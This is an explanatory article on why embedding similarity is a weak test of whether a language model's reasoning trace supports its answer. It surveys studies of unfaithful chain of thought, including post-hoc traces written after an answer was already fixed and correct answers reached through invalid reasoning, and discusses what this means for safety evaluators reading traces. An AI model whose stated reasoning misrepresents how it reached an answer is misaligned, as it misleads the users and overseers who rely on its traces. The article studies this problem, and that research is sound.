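# Why semantic similarity is a weak proxy for whether reasoning supports a conclusion

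## What does it mean for reasoning to support an answer?

A large language model is a program that produces text in response to a prompt. Many current models write out step-by-step working before they answer a question. Researchers call this working a reasoning trace, or a chain of thought. Traces help models solve hard problems, and people can also inspect them. A user can check the working behind a calculation, and a safety evaluator can look for signs that a model noticed a restriction or weighed a risk. Both kinds of inspection assume some connection between the trace and the answer.

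*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025), a survey, divides each case of step-by-step reasoning into a query (everything the model receives), a trace and an answer. Suppose the query contains three facts: a ferry leaves at 9:00, the drive to the dock takes 40 minutes, and Ana leaves home at 8:30. The question is whether Ana catches the ferry. The model repeats the facts in its trace and answers, "Ana misses the ferry." The trace gives good grounds for that answer, since Ana cannot reach the dock before 9:10. "Ana catches the ferry" would contradict the same trace, even though the two answers differ by only one word.

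Reasoning supports an answer if the reasoning, as written, gives good grounds for the answer. This is a relation between texts, so anyone can check it by working through the transcript. Dependence, by contrast, is causal and means that the model's answer would change if its reasoning changed. The ferry transcript doesn't show whether the answer depended on the reasoning. The model may have worked out the arrival time and then answered, or it may have reached the answer as soon as it read the question and written the working afterwards.

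### Entailment and weaker support

The strongest kind of support is entailment. *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), a test set for how models handle negation, defines three relations between a premise p and a hypothesis q. If p is true, then q must be true under entailment, must be false under contradiction, and can be either if the pair is neutral. The three ferry facts, taken together as the premise, entail "Ana misses the ferry" and contradict "Ana catches the ferry". "Ana waits for the next ferry" is neutral, because she might go home instead.

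Strictly speaking, the three facts guarantee that Ana misses the ferry only if the ferry leaves on time, Ana is heading for the dock, and she drives no faster than usual. Research on language mostly lets readers fill in such assumptions. *Natural Language Inference from Multiple Premises* (2017) follows a standard definition in which one text entails another if people who read the first would usually conclude that the second is "most likely true". Annotators' judgments decide the label, a practice that *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes as "entailment by democracy". This is reasonable for studying everyday language but riskier for checking a proof, where the mistake may be a gap that most readers overlook.

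Good reasoning also doesn't require true premises. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Validity and Soundness* defines a deductive argument as valid if its form makes it impossible for the premises to be true and the conclusion false, and as sound if it is valid and its premises are true. Suppose the timetable is out of date and the ferry leaves at 9:15. The reasoning about Ana is still valid, but one premise is false, and she catches the ferry with five minutes to spare. If the timetable is correct, a trace that adds 40 minutes to 8:30 and gets 9:20 still reaches the right answer despite its error. So a correct answer is weak evidence that the reasoning supports it, and valid reasoning can lead to a wrong answer when a premise is false.

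Much everyday and scientific reasoning supports its conclusion without entailing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) treats entailment as total support and inductive evidence as support in degrees. Logicians often write the degree of support as a conditional probability, P(C | B) = r, which means that the conclusion C has probability r given the premises B. If every raven in a random sample of 3,200 is black, that strongly supports the claim that all ravens are black, although a white one may exist. If 62 percent of a random sample of 400 voters favour a candidate, that supports, with a probability of at least 0.95, the conclusion that between 57 and 67 percent of all registered voters do.

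An inductive version of the ferry trace might record that Ana missed the 9:00 ferry on 19 of the last 20 mornings when she left at 8:30. That is good evidence that she will miss it today, though news that the ferry is delayed would weaken it. Under the strict definitions, both this record and a remark about the colour of her car are neutral towards "Ana misses the ferry". The three labels therefore cannot separate strong evidence from irrelevant remarks unless annotators read "entailment" loosely.

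A trace usually has several steps, and a fault can enter at any of them. Lee and Hockenmaier sort the criteria for judging steps into four:

- Groundedness: the step is true according to the query. "The ferry leaves at 9:30" fails.
- Validity: the step contains no error. In factual tasks this usually means that earlier steps entail it, or at least do not contradict it; in mathematics it means that the calculation is correct. "8:30 plus 40 minutes is 8:50" fails.
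- Coherence: earlier steps supply whatever the step takes for granted. A trace that opens with "Since she arrives at 9:10" fails, even though the figure is right.
- Utility: the step contributes to reaching the correct answer. "Many people travel by ferry" contributes nothing.

A single step can fail several criteria. (Lee and Hockenmaier call groundedness "factuality" in the published version of the survey.) Support is mostly a matter of validity and coherence. Utility comes closest to dependence, because one way to estimate utility is to measure the probability of reaching the correct answer from a given step. They still differ, because a step that pushes a model towards a wrong answer has low utility even though the answer may depend on it completely.

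### Support without dependence, and the reverse

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, describe dependence by the route information takes from the prompt to the answer, either through the trace or directly. They call a trace C sufficient if the entropy H(A | C) is low, meaning that little uncertainty about the answer A remains once the trace is known. They call it necessary if changing it changes the answer. A trace can be sufficient without being necessary, and they point out that necessity "cannot be read off transcripts alone". A sufficient trace also may not support the answer. A trace that consisted only of "The answer is that Ana misses the ferry" would leave almost no uncertainty about the answer but give no grounds for it.

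Support and dependence can combine in four ways, and the ferry question could produce any of them.

| | The answer depends on the trace | The answer does not depend on the trace |
|---|---|---|
| **The trace supports the answer** | The model works out that Ana arrives at 9:10 and answers "misses". If someone changes the arrival time to 8:50, it answers "catches". | The model settles on "misses" while reading the question, then writes a correct calculation. Changing the calculation leaves the answer as it was. |
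| **The trace does not support the answer** | The trace ignores the drive: 8:30 is before 9:00, so the model answers "catches". If someone changes 8:30 to 9:05, it answers "misses". | The trace adds 40 minutes to 8:30 and gets 8:50. The model answers "misses" anyway, having taken the answer straight from the question. |

A model that ignores the drive has made an ordinary mistake, and a reader who spots the gap has found the real cause of the wrong answer. Lee and Hockenmaier call cases like the last one shortcut reasoning, in which a model writes an invalid trace but gets the correct answer directly from the query. It is harder to notice when a model writes a calculation that supports an answer it had already reached, because a reader who checks the calculation and finds nothing wrong naturally concludes that it produced the answer.

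In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) looked for early answers in two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. They cut reasoning traces short and made the model answer. They also trained probes, small classifiers that predict the final answer from the model's internal activity, and asked another language model whether the partial trace showed a final answer yet. On MMLU-Redux, a set of multiple-choice questions that mainly require recall, the probes and the forced answers matched the model's eventual choice from early in the trace, well before the other language model could identify it. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, the accuracy of all three methods rose gradually.

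Boppana and colleagues compared how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose along the trace. A difference in slope near zero means that the answer became readable from the text about as fast as from the internal state. For DeepSeek-R1 the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS it was 0.435 and 0.227, a much smaller contrast between easy and hard questions. These results bear on dependence, but none of the three methods measures the quality of the reasoning, so a trace whose answer was fixed early could belong in either cell of the table's right-hand column.

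### Two meanings of faithfulness

Faithfulness is how accurately a reasoning trace represents the process that produced the answer. This definition follows Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They contrast faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and warn that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues also ask whether the stated reasoning matches the model's actual process for answering. An answer's dependence on the trace is only part of faithfulness, because the trace can still leave out something else that influenced the answer, such as a hint in the prompt.

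Lee and Hockenmaier observe that the word has at least one other, more common meaning in the literature: logical consistency between a text and the query or the earlier steps. This meaning is much closer to support. Some researchers combine both meanings in one definition. For example, the definition in *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) requires a model's thinking to be procedurally correct and causally coupled to the final answer.

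The double meaning affects data as well as definitions. For *FaithCoT-Bench*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) collected over 1,000 traces, and two experts labelled each one faithful or unfaithful. They attributed 41.66 percent of the unfaithful traces to post-hoc reasoning, in which the model constructs steps to justify an answer it has already chosen, and 57.71 percent to spurious chains, in which the steps fail to connect with the question or the answer. A spurious chain is visible in the text, but post-hoc reasoning is a claim about cause. The experts had to infer it from signs such as selective explanation, because nobody can observe the model's internal reasoning directly. Their high agreement (a Cohen's kappa between 81 and 97, where 100 is perfect) shows that two careful readers see the same signs, but it doesn't establish whether the model had chosen its answer beforehand.

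Santano (2026), in *Reasoning Consistency Scanning*, avoids the ambiguity by giving the textual property its own name, consistency. A transcript is consistent if a reader can draw a line of thought from the reasoning to the answer. An evaluator can check this in old transcripts without access to the model, but Santano accepts that consistent reasoning can still be entirely post-hoc.

### Three kinds of measure

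The cheapest automatic measure compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a text, and the model that produces it has learned to place related texts near each other. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings u and v:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the matching entries of the two vectors and adds up the results. The denominator multiplies the vectors' lengths, so that only their directions affect the cosine. For u = (3, 4) and v = (4, 3), the cosine is 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96. A value of 1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle and -1 opposite directions. Real embeddings often have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. An evaluator who applies it to the ferry trace and "Ana misses the ferry" learns roughly whether the two texts concern related things, but the opposite answer, "Ana catches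 the ferry", concerns the same things.

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of labelling a premise and a hypothesis as entailment, contradiction or neutral. The evaluator gives an NLI model the trace as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis. In the ferry example, the task is to determine whether the three facts, if true, mean that Ana must miss the ferry, must catch it, or could do either. A model that did this perfectly would label one of the two possible answers entailment and the other contradiction. The correct label depends on whether the trace supports the answer, not on whether the language model calculated the answer or guessed it.

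A counterfactual intervention is an edit to the trace or the question, made to see whether the answer changes. For example, an evaluator might change Ana's departure time in the trace from 8:30 to 8:10 and let the model finish. Ana would now arrive at 8:50, so a model that relies on its trace should switch to "Ana catches the ferry". If it still answers "misses", it probably took the answer from the question, where the time is still 8:30. This tests whether the answer depends on the reasoning, but not whether the reasoning is good. A model that ignores the drive and only compares the departure time with 9:00 also changes its answer when Ana's departure moves from 8:30 to 9:05.

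## How often do models give answers that their reasoning does not support?

Published rates range from below 1 percent to above 50 percent because studies differ in the models they test, the problems they use and what they count as a failure. Some failures are easy to recognise, such as a trace about the wrong subject, but a trace with one wrong number can look almost identical to a sound one.

### Derivations that a program can check

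Programs cannot reliably check reasoning in ordinary English, so Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, used iGSM, a synthetic set of school arithmetic problems. A generator produces each problem together with a complete map of how its quantities depend on one another. In one problem, each manatee has 18 ilea (parts of the intestine), a salt marsh has 3 more manatees than that, and each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees. The question is how many organs the marsh has. Arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. The marsh has 21 manatees, each with 21 + 18 = 39 organs, which becomes 16. The answer is 21 × 16 = 336, which becomes 14.

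Each sentence of a trace names one quantity, gives it a letter and calculates it from earlier letters. A checker accepts the trace if it passes four tests:

- It uses no letter before defining it.
- Each step uses exactly the quantities that the map prescribes.
- The arithmetic is correct.
- The last step defines the quantity in the question.

Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch. The models had 124 million parameters and a design similar to GPT-2 (2019). The training problems needed at most 15 operations, and every training trace was valid. The tests used 4,096 problems at each length, including lengths beyond the training range.

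| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| Invalid traces that pass every check of format and arithmetic | 19 | 200 | 384 |

At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces contained no visible slip. The checker could find their faults only by comparing the trace with the problem, and in 377 of the 384 cases a step used the wrong quantity. The final answer was usually still correct by luck. In 234 cases the step produced the right value anyway, often because the wrong quantity happened to equal the right one, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero erased the error. Zeros are so common in iGSM that a model could score about 15 percent by always answering 0, so errors probably cancel more easily there than in ordinary arithmetic.

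The checker is also stricter than necessary for judging whether a trace supports its answer. In the manatee problem, it would reject a step that used the number of manatees in place of the number of salivary glands, even though the two are equal in the problem. In another problem, it rejected a trace for writing a capital U after defining only a lowercase u. But it does not check how a step combines quantities, so a trace can multiply the wrong pairs and still pass. The 31.6 percent figure therefore measures exactly how often traces depart from the prescribed derivation, but only roughly how often answers are unsupported.

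The mismatch was much more obvious in a second experiment, where Puduppully and colleagues trained models on traces from unrelated problems. These models still correctly answered 82 percent of problems within the training range, mostly the short ones, but never wrote a valid trace. One correct answer about a shark's bones followed a trace about canned peas and broth. A model that learned to answer without a trace scored 88 percent, so most problems in this range did not require written working. Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating directly from such small models to frontier systems.

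### Answers that do not follow from the trace

Larger models reason in ordinary prose, so a reader has to judge whether the reasoning supports the answer. In *Beg to Differ*, Ovalle, Ross and colleagues (2025) removed the final answer from each trace and asked a reader which answer the remaining text supported. The reader could choose any of the original multiple-choice options or "inconclusive". They counted a trace as inconsistent if the reader's choice differed from the model's answer. This method comes close to testing support directly, and it works whether the model's answer is right or wrong.

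The traces came from six models answering questions about history, politics and global facts in English, Spanish, Hindi, Arabic, Ukrainian and Korean. Ovalle and colleagues first translated the non-English traces into English. Two experts used about 100 traces to list types of error, and human annotators then produced 72 annotations of the main data. Pairs of annotators chose the same answer 80 percent of the time. The language model Llama-4-Scout applied the same procedure to about 65,000 traces.

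| Share of traces that do not support the answer (range across six models) | English | Korean |
|---|---|---|
| All answers | 0.9–3.1% | 8.5–13.3% |
| Correct answers only | 0.6–2.0% | 6.3–8.9% |
| Wrong answers only | 3.4–12.9% | 18.0–28.1% |

Most of the other languages fell between these two. Every model's average rate was higher in the four languages with non-Latin scripts than in English and Spanish, usually about twice as high. The exact figures are uncertain because the judge matched the human consensus on only 62.5 percent of 24 test items. Poor translation may also explain part of the gap between languages. A Spanish speaker found errors in 2 of 30 translations, but Ovalle and colleagues describe no similar check for Korean.

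The most common errors the judge flagged were ambiguous facts (24 percent), unsupported claims (23 percent) and illogical leaps (18 percent). An ambiguous fact is too vague to settle the question, an unsupported claim comes without evidence, and an illogical leap is a conclusion that does not follow. Only an illogical leap always means that the reasoning fails to support the conclusion. In one published example, the trace has no data for its claims that Africa is the poorest region, with steady economic growth and the fastest population growth, and it picks option D, which fits that description. The judge flagged an unsupported claim, but the trace does support option D. The judge also recorded the trace as favouring option A, which the trace had rejected.

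Safety evaluations often have no single correct answer, so an evaluator can only ask whether the response fits the reasoning. Santano used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge this in transcripts from three models: Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and gpt-oss-120b. After setting aside transcripts with no answer, the judge checked for six kinds of inconsistency in a fixed order and assigned the first that applied:

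1. Absent reasoning does not engage with the question, for example because it only restates it.
2. Contradictory reasoning argues for incompatible conclusions.
3. Apparent confusion builds towards no conclusion.
4. In a reversal, the reasoning reaches one conclusion and the answer commits to another.
5. In an abandonment, the answer ignores specific considerations that the reasoning raised.
6. Perfunctory reasoning is too thin to have plausibly produced such a specific answer.

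The judge flagged between 0 and 26 percent of transcripts for giving an answer that the reasoning did not support, depending on the model and the questions. On MORU, an evaluation with open-ended moral questions, it flagged about 1 percent of transcripts from DeepSeek and Gemini and 10 percent from gpt-oss. Rates were mostly higher on multiple-choice questions from SAD, which tests what a model knows about itself and its situation. The highest rate was Gemini's 26 percent on questions about which stage of a model's development a text came from. In one of these transcripts, Gemini favoured "evaluation" at the end of its reasoning but answered "pretraining".

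Perfunctory and absent reasoning made up most of the flagged cases, and some of these may reflect how providers release traces. Gemini supplies only a summary of its reasoning, so a trace may look perfunctory because the summary left out detail. At least one DeepSeek transcript with "absent" reasoning had an empty reasoning field, which gives a reader no grounds for the answer but is weak evidence that the model reasoned badly. In a test on 60 labelled transcripts, many of which Santano had altered by hand to create inconsistencies, the judge had a recall of 0.71 overall but caught none of the five with contradictory reasoning. The low number of contradictions it found in the real transcripts is therefore a poor guide to how common they are.

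### Errors behind correct answers

In *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked experts with doctoral-level training to find the first error in step-by-step solutions to math problems. Of 500 solutions with correct final answers to olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection, 259 (51.8 percent) contained an error, and Lee and Hockenmaier cite this rate. The rate was 3.5 percent on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school problems, and 18.8 percent and 32.2 percent on two harder collections, MATH and OlympiadBench.

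The solutions came from open Llama and Qwen models available in 2024. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30 percent of all solutions because the experts could not agree on them, and counted any error as a fault, including a missing justification. Among the remaining solutions with correct answers, 51.8 percent had at least one fault, but this figure doesn't show how often the fault undermined the answer.

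Later results depend heavily on the model and the grading. *Solving Inequality Proofs with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Grok 3 mini reached the right answer on 71.5 percent of problems, but only 6.0 percent of its solutions passed when the steps also had to be correct. For *The Open Proof Corpus*, Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues (2025) recruited former olympiad participants and finalists in national selection to grade proofs. Requiring a correct proof as well as a correct answer lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy by 8 percent and o3's by almost 30 percent. These models are now old. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 scored 97 percent on two leading final-answer contests, and that the best models also did well on difficult proof contests.

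In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions from three newer models, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very difficult problems. Of the 154 solutions with correct answers, 24 (15.6 percent) contained a false step. In 8 of these the model repaired the error or made it while exploring an approach, in 7 the error concerned a side remark, and in 7 it was a slip in calculation or algebra that could not change the answer. Only the remaining 2, or 1.3 percent of the solutions with correct answers, had a serious failure in the argument for the answer.

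One of those two cases involved a violin with a mute on its bridge. The question asked whether a resonance frequency goes up or down, and the model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases. The answer was right, since the mute's added mass also lowers the frequency, but the model argued from amplitude instead of frequency. The 1.3 percent figure is very imprecise because it rests on only two cases. It may also be too low, since Yeadon and colleagues did not count a plausible claim as an error just because its justification was incomplete.

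Harmless errors are common in other long traces too. *ReasoningFlow* (2026) found that about 89 percent of erroneous steps were not used to derive the final answer, and the figure barely changed when a different language model annotated the links between steps. Counting traces with errors can therefore greatly overstate the number of unsupported answers.

### Would a faulty trace still resemble its answer?

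None of these studies measured how closely a faulty trace resembled the answer, but their definitions and examples make it possible to judge the resemblance. The table shows each type of failure as a version of the ferry problem, in which Ana leaves at 8:30, drives for 40 minutes and misses the 9:00 ferry.

| Failure | Example of trace → answer | Same topic? | Same wording? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong quantity | "The café opens at 8:30, and 40 minutes later is 9:10, so Ana misses the ferry" → "misses" | Yes | Yes |
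| False step, right answer | "8:30 plus 40 minutes is 9:20, so Ana misses the ferry" → "misses" | Yes | Yes |
| Illogical leap | "8:30 is before 9:00, so Ana catches the ferry" → "catches" | Yes | Yes |
| Unsupported claim | "Ana obviously misses the ferry" → "misses" | Yes | Yes |
| Ambiguous fact | "People who leave around then often miss the ferry" → "misses" | Yes | Mostly |
| Contradictory reasoning | "Ana misses the ferry. Ana catches the ferry" → either | Yes | Yes |
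| Reversal | "Ana arrives at 9:10 and misses the ferry" → "catches" | Yes | All but one word |
| Abandonment | "The drive takes 40 minutes, which matters here" → "catches, since 8:30 is before 9:00" | Yes | Partly |
| Apparent confusion | "The ferry, the dock, 40 minutes, perhaps later" → "misses" | Yes | Partly |
| Perfunctory reasoning | "Ferries run on time" → "misses by ten minutes" | Yes | Little |
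| Absent reasoning, question restated | "Does Ana catch the ferry?" → "misses" | Yes | Mostly |
| Absent reasoning, empty field | (nothing) → "misses" | Nothing to compare | Nothing to compare |
| Trace from another problem | "The peas cost 2 and the broth costs 3" → "misses" | No | No |

Only a trace from another problem changes the topic, and Puduppully and colleagues had to train models on mismatched traces to get them to produce such traces reliably. Ovalle and colleagues also list irrelevant content and garbled translation, which would reduce the shared wording but not necessarily change the topic. In most of the other cases, the trace still contains the words that make it look relevant.

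An unsupported answer can even appear word for word in the trace. *TrAC* (2026), which proposes a way to estimate whether an answer is correct, gives an invented example in which the trace ends with "x - 2 = 8" and the model answers 8. The trace supports 10, which does not appear in it.

### Why the rates cannot be pooled

The solutions that Yeadon and colleagues collected show how much a rate depends on its definition. Of the 237 solutions, 107 (45 percent) contain an error. Solutions that contain an error but reach the correct answer make up 10 percent of all solutions and 15.6 percent of those with correct answers. Solutions that reach the correct answer without a valid argument make up less than 1 percent of the total. These rates measure different things, so averaging them would be meaningless.

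The studies also count different faults. If a trace adds 40 minutes to 8:30, gets 9:20 and concludes that Ana misses the ferry, Zheng and colleagues would count the error. Ovalle and colleagues would count the trace as consistent, because its text points to the model's answer. If the trace correctly gets 9:10 but the model answers "catches", Ovalle and colleagues would count a mismatch. The 51.8 percent figure covers only correct answers, so it would exclude this case.

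Even studies that count the same kind of fault may grade it differently. *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) let annotators overlook minor errors that did not affect the answer. *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026) used language models to score each step from 0 to 1, and counted a trace as flawed if its average fell below 0.8. Under that rule, a ten-step trace with one completely wrong step scores 0.9 and passes, even if the answer depends on that step. Zheng and colleagues would count the same trace as an error.

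The choice of problems matters at least as much. Puduppully and colleagues' rate rose from 0.5 to 31.6 percent as problems grew from 15 to 23 operations, with the same model and checker. A combined rate would therefore depend mostly on how many hard problems each study included.

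## Why can two texts be similar without one supporting the other?

Most of the faulty traces in the ferry table keep the topic and most of the wording of their answers. An embedding model tends to place such texts close together because it learns from examples of which texts belong near each other, and those examples rarely concern whether one text proves another.

### How embedding models learn what counts as close

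The usual method is contrastive learning. Trainers collect pairs of related texts, called positives, and adjust the model so that the embeddings in each pair move together while those of other texts, called negatives, move apart. For sentence embeddings, Gao, Yao and Chen (2021), in *SimCSE*, minimise this loss for pair i in a batch of N pairs:

ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ⁺)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ⁺)/τ) ]

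Here hᵢ and hᵢ⁺ are the embeddings of the two texts in the pair, and the sum covers the second text of every pair in the batch. The temperature τ is a small number that magnifies differences between cosines. The loss falls when a text has a higher cosine with its own partner than with the partners of other texts, which are called in-batch negatives. These negatives add little computation because the model has already embedded them, and larger batches generally give better results, according to *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026).

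Suppose a batch has 64 pairs and τ is 0.05, the value in *SNCSE* (2022), by Wang, Li and colleagues. "Ana misses the ferry" has a cosine of 0.8 with its partner, "Ana is too late for the ferry", and 0.3 with each of the 63 negatives. The loss is log(1 + 63e⁻¹⁰), or about 0.003, so training on this pair would barely change the model. "Ana catches the ferry" might also have a cosine of 0.8 with the first sentence, but it isn't in the batch, so it doesn't affect the loss. If the trainers added it as a negative, the loss would rise to about 0.69.

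Negatives are usually unrelated sentences, as *SDA* (2022) points out, so a model can often reject them by topic or vocabulary alone. Positives can encourage the same shortcut. In the version of SimCSE that needs no labelled data, each positive pair is one sentence embedded twice, with about a tenth of the values inside the network randomly switched off each time so that the two embeddings differ slightly. Wang and colleagues argue that training on pairs with identical wording leads to feature suppression, in which a model fails to separate similar wording from similar meaning. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) found a related bias in search models, which score "US" against "US" higher than "US" against "United States".

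Gao and colleagues also trained models on labelled NLI pairs and tested them on a benchmark of human similarity ratings. The scores below are rank correlations with those ratings, multiplied by 100.

| Pairs that the model learned to place close together | Score |
|---|---|
| Entailment | 84.9 |
| Neutral | 82.9 |
| The same sentence twice | 82.5 |
| Contradiction | 77.6 |
| Entailment, with contradictions as extra negatives | 86.2 |

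Even a model trained to pull contradictory sentences together ranked pairs by similarity much as people do. Some of that ability came from BERT, the language model that Gao and colleagues started with, but the contradictory pairs also share a topic, and topic strongly affects similarity ratings. Wang and colleagues found that treating negated sentences as ordinary negatives lowered their model's average score on benchmarks of human similarity ratings from 78.2 to 74.4. The score rose to 79.0 when they instead kept each negation slightly further from the original sentence than the positive. This suggests that a model needs to keep a sentence and its negation fairly close to score well on these benchmarks.

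Recent models still use this method. *Gemini Embedding 2* (Shanbhogue, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google model that averages the vectors of all the word pieces in a text and converts the result to 3,072 numbers. The team trained it using a contrastive loss with cosine similarity, first on many "potentially noisy" pairs of queries and targets. For many of the tasks, a later stage added hard negatives, which are wrong targets that resemble the right one. *Giga-Embeddings* (2026) describes a similar sequence of training stages.

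Hard negatives teach finer distinctions, but in search a negative is usually a passage that doesn't answer the query. Passages stating that Ana catches the ferry and that she misses it both answer "Does Ana catch the ferry?", so neither would usually count as a negative. Some developers also discard the hardest negatives. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* (2026), which describes a model that searches images of document pages, dropped any candidate whose similarity to the query was at least 95 percent of the correct page's, because it might be a correct answer that nobody had labelled. The same filter applied to sentences could remove near-copies that differ only by a "not".

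Trainers can also target negation directly. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) describes training that moves "I will go to school" towards "I will probably go to school" and away from "I will not go to school". Better such examples can correct much of the bias towards shared wording, but the comparison still reduces two texts to a single cosine.

### Entailment has a direction

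"Ana has a red bicycle" entails "Ana has a bicycle", but the reverse fails because her bicycle might be blue. Cosine similarity gives both orders the same score, since u · v equals v · u, so any threshold accepts both inferences or rejects both. Vilnis and McCallum (2014) point out in *Word Representations via Gaussian Embedding* that dot products and Euclidean distance have the same limitation. Symmetric models do no better than chance on a test of the direction of implication, as Holt (2019) notes in *Probabilistic Models of Relational Implication*, a thesis on when one relation implies another.

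The risk with reasoning traces is that the answer claims more than the trace establishes. If a trace shows only that Ana reaches the dock after 9:00, it doesn't support the answer "Ana reaches the dock at 9:10". If the two statements were swapped, the trace would support the answer, because arriving at 9:10 entails arriving after 9:00. Cosine similarity is the same in both cases because it doesn't depend on the order of the texts.

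Some systems give different scores when the two texts are swapped. Gemini Embedding 2 can attach a task label, such as "question answering" or "fact checking", to the query but not to the target, so swapping them may change the score. The difference reflects the texts' roles in a search, not which one is the premise. Human judgments of similarity also depend on order. *Circles are like Ellipses, or Ellipses are like Circles?* (Zhang, Campbell and colleagues, 2020) builds on the psychologist Amos Tversky's work on this asymmetry. "Ellipses are like circles" sounds more natural than "circles are like ellipses", but a cosine cannot reflect the difference.

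### Premises can prove together what none proves alone

The three ferry facts together entail that Ana misses the ferry, but no single fact does. An evaluator who compares the answer with one sentence at a time therefore never compares it with the full argument. Some of the scores in ROSCOE, a set of metrics for reasoning traces, work this way.

Combining the separate scores does not solve the problem. Suppose Ana and Ben each take either the morning or the evening ferry, and the answer is "Ana and Ben take the same ferry". Let a₁ and a₂ be the similarities between the answer and the sentences "Ana takes the morning ferry" and "Ana takes the evening ferry". Let b₁ and b₂ be the corresponding similarities for Ben.

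| Trace | Relation to the answer | Average similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Both take the morning ferry | Entails it | (a₁ + b₁)/2 |
| Both take the evening ferry | Entails it | (a₂ + b₂)/2 |
| Ana morning, Ben evening | Contradicts it | (a₁ + b₂)/2 |
| Ana evening, Ben morning | Contradicts it | (a₂ + b₁)/2 |

The two supporting averages add up to (a₁ + a₂ + b₁ + b₂)/2, and so do the two contradicting averages. So no threshold can have both supporting traces above it and both contradicting traces below it, however good the embeddings are.

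Taking the highest sentence score in each trace also fails. If both supporting traces pass, each contains a sentence above the threshold, and that sentence also appears in a contradicting trace, so that trace passes too. Taking the lowest score fails because both supporting traces pass only if all four sentences are above the threshold, and then the contradicting traces pass as well.

An evaluator can avoid this problem by embedding the whole trace as one text. The model then processes the sentences together, so the embedding could reflect what they jointly imply. But the embedding also has to represent everything else in the trace, and contrastive training does little to make the model infer when Ana arrives.

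### Irrelevant additions and restated answers

If some premises entail a conclusion, adding another premise cannot undo the entailment. Holt defines "p implies q" as "not both p and not-q". An extra premise can only rule out situations, so it cannot create one in which all the premises are true and the conclusion is false. If the ferry trace also mentioned that Ana's car is blue and that she likes jazz, its three original facts would still entail that she misses the ferry.

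These additions can nevertheless lower the similarity. As a simple model, treat a trace's embedding as the average of its sentences' embeddings. One sentence has a cosine of 0.9 with the answer, and k irrelevant sentences are at right angles to the answer, to that sentence and to each other. The cosine between the trace and the answer is then

0.9 / √(k + 1)

Adding one irrelevant sentence lowers the similarity to 0.64, and adding three lowers it to 0.45. In real models, the words in different sentences influence one another before averaging, so the fall would not follow this formula exactly. Still, a long trace that explores several approaches before finding a valid argument could score lower than a short, unfounded assertion.

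Inductive support is different because new information can weaken it. Ana's record of missed ferries suggests that she will miss this one, but less strongly if the ferry is delayed. Adding a sentence about the delay to the trace may even raise the similarity score, since the sentence is about the same ferry. So the score may not fall when an added sentence weakens support, even though it can fall when the added sentence is irrelevant and leaves support unchanged.

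If a trace only repeats the answer, "Ana misses the ferry", its cosine similarity with the answer is 1. The trace also entails the answer, because every statement entails itself, so it would pass an entailment test even though it gives no reason to believe the claim. To catch this, an evaluator has to check whether the question or the earlier steps justify what the trace asserts.

Good derivations usually end with their conclusion, so restating the answer isn't always a fault. But if an evaluator scores a text only by its sentence most similar to the answer, a careful derivation and a bare assertion can get the same score because both state the answer. Removing the final answer before scoring, as Ovalle and colleagues did, would help, although a paraphrase such as "she will be too late to board" could remain.

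### How far can premises favour a conclusion over its negation?

Let p, c and n be the embeddings of the premises, the conclusion and the negated conclusion, each scaled to length 1 so that dot products are cosines. The difference between the premises' two scores is

p · c − p · n = p · (c − n)

A dot product can't be larger in size than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). Since p has length 1,

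|p · c − p · n| ≤ ‖c − n‖

The squared length of c − n is c · c + n · n − 2c · n, which equals 2 − 2c · n. Therefore

|p · c − p · n| ≤ √(2 − 2c · n)

If a conclusion and its negation have a cosine similarity of 0.98, the premises' cosine similarities to the two can differ by at most √(2 − 2 × 0.98) = 0.20. This holds for any premises, including a complete proof of the conclusion.

| Cosine between conclusion and negation | Largest possible difference in scores |
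|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.20 |
| 0.93 | 0.37 |
| 0.80 | 0.63 |

The first two rows are realistic for older models. Wang and colleagues found that cosines between sentences and their negations peaked at about 0.93 for SimCSE and 0.98 for one version of their own model. At 0.93 the bound is not very restrictive, so it doesn't prove by itself that similarity must fail.

The difference between the premises' scores with the conclusion and with its negation is usually smaller than the bound, because the bound is reached only if p points exactly along c − n. If the cosine between c and n is 0.98, the premises would then score 0.10 with the conclusion and −0.10 with its negation, as if they were almost unrelated to either. Premises about the same events normally score much higher with both.

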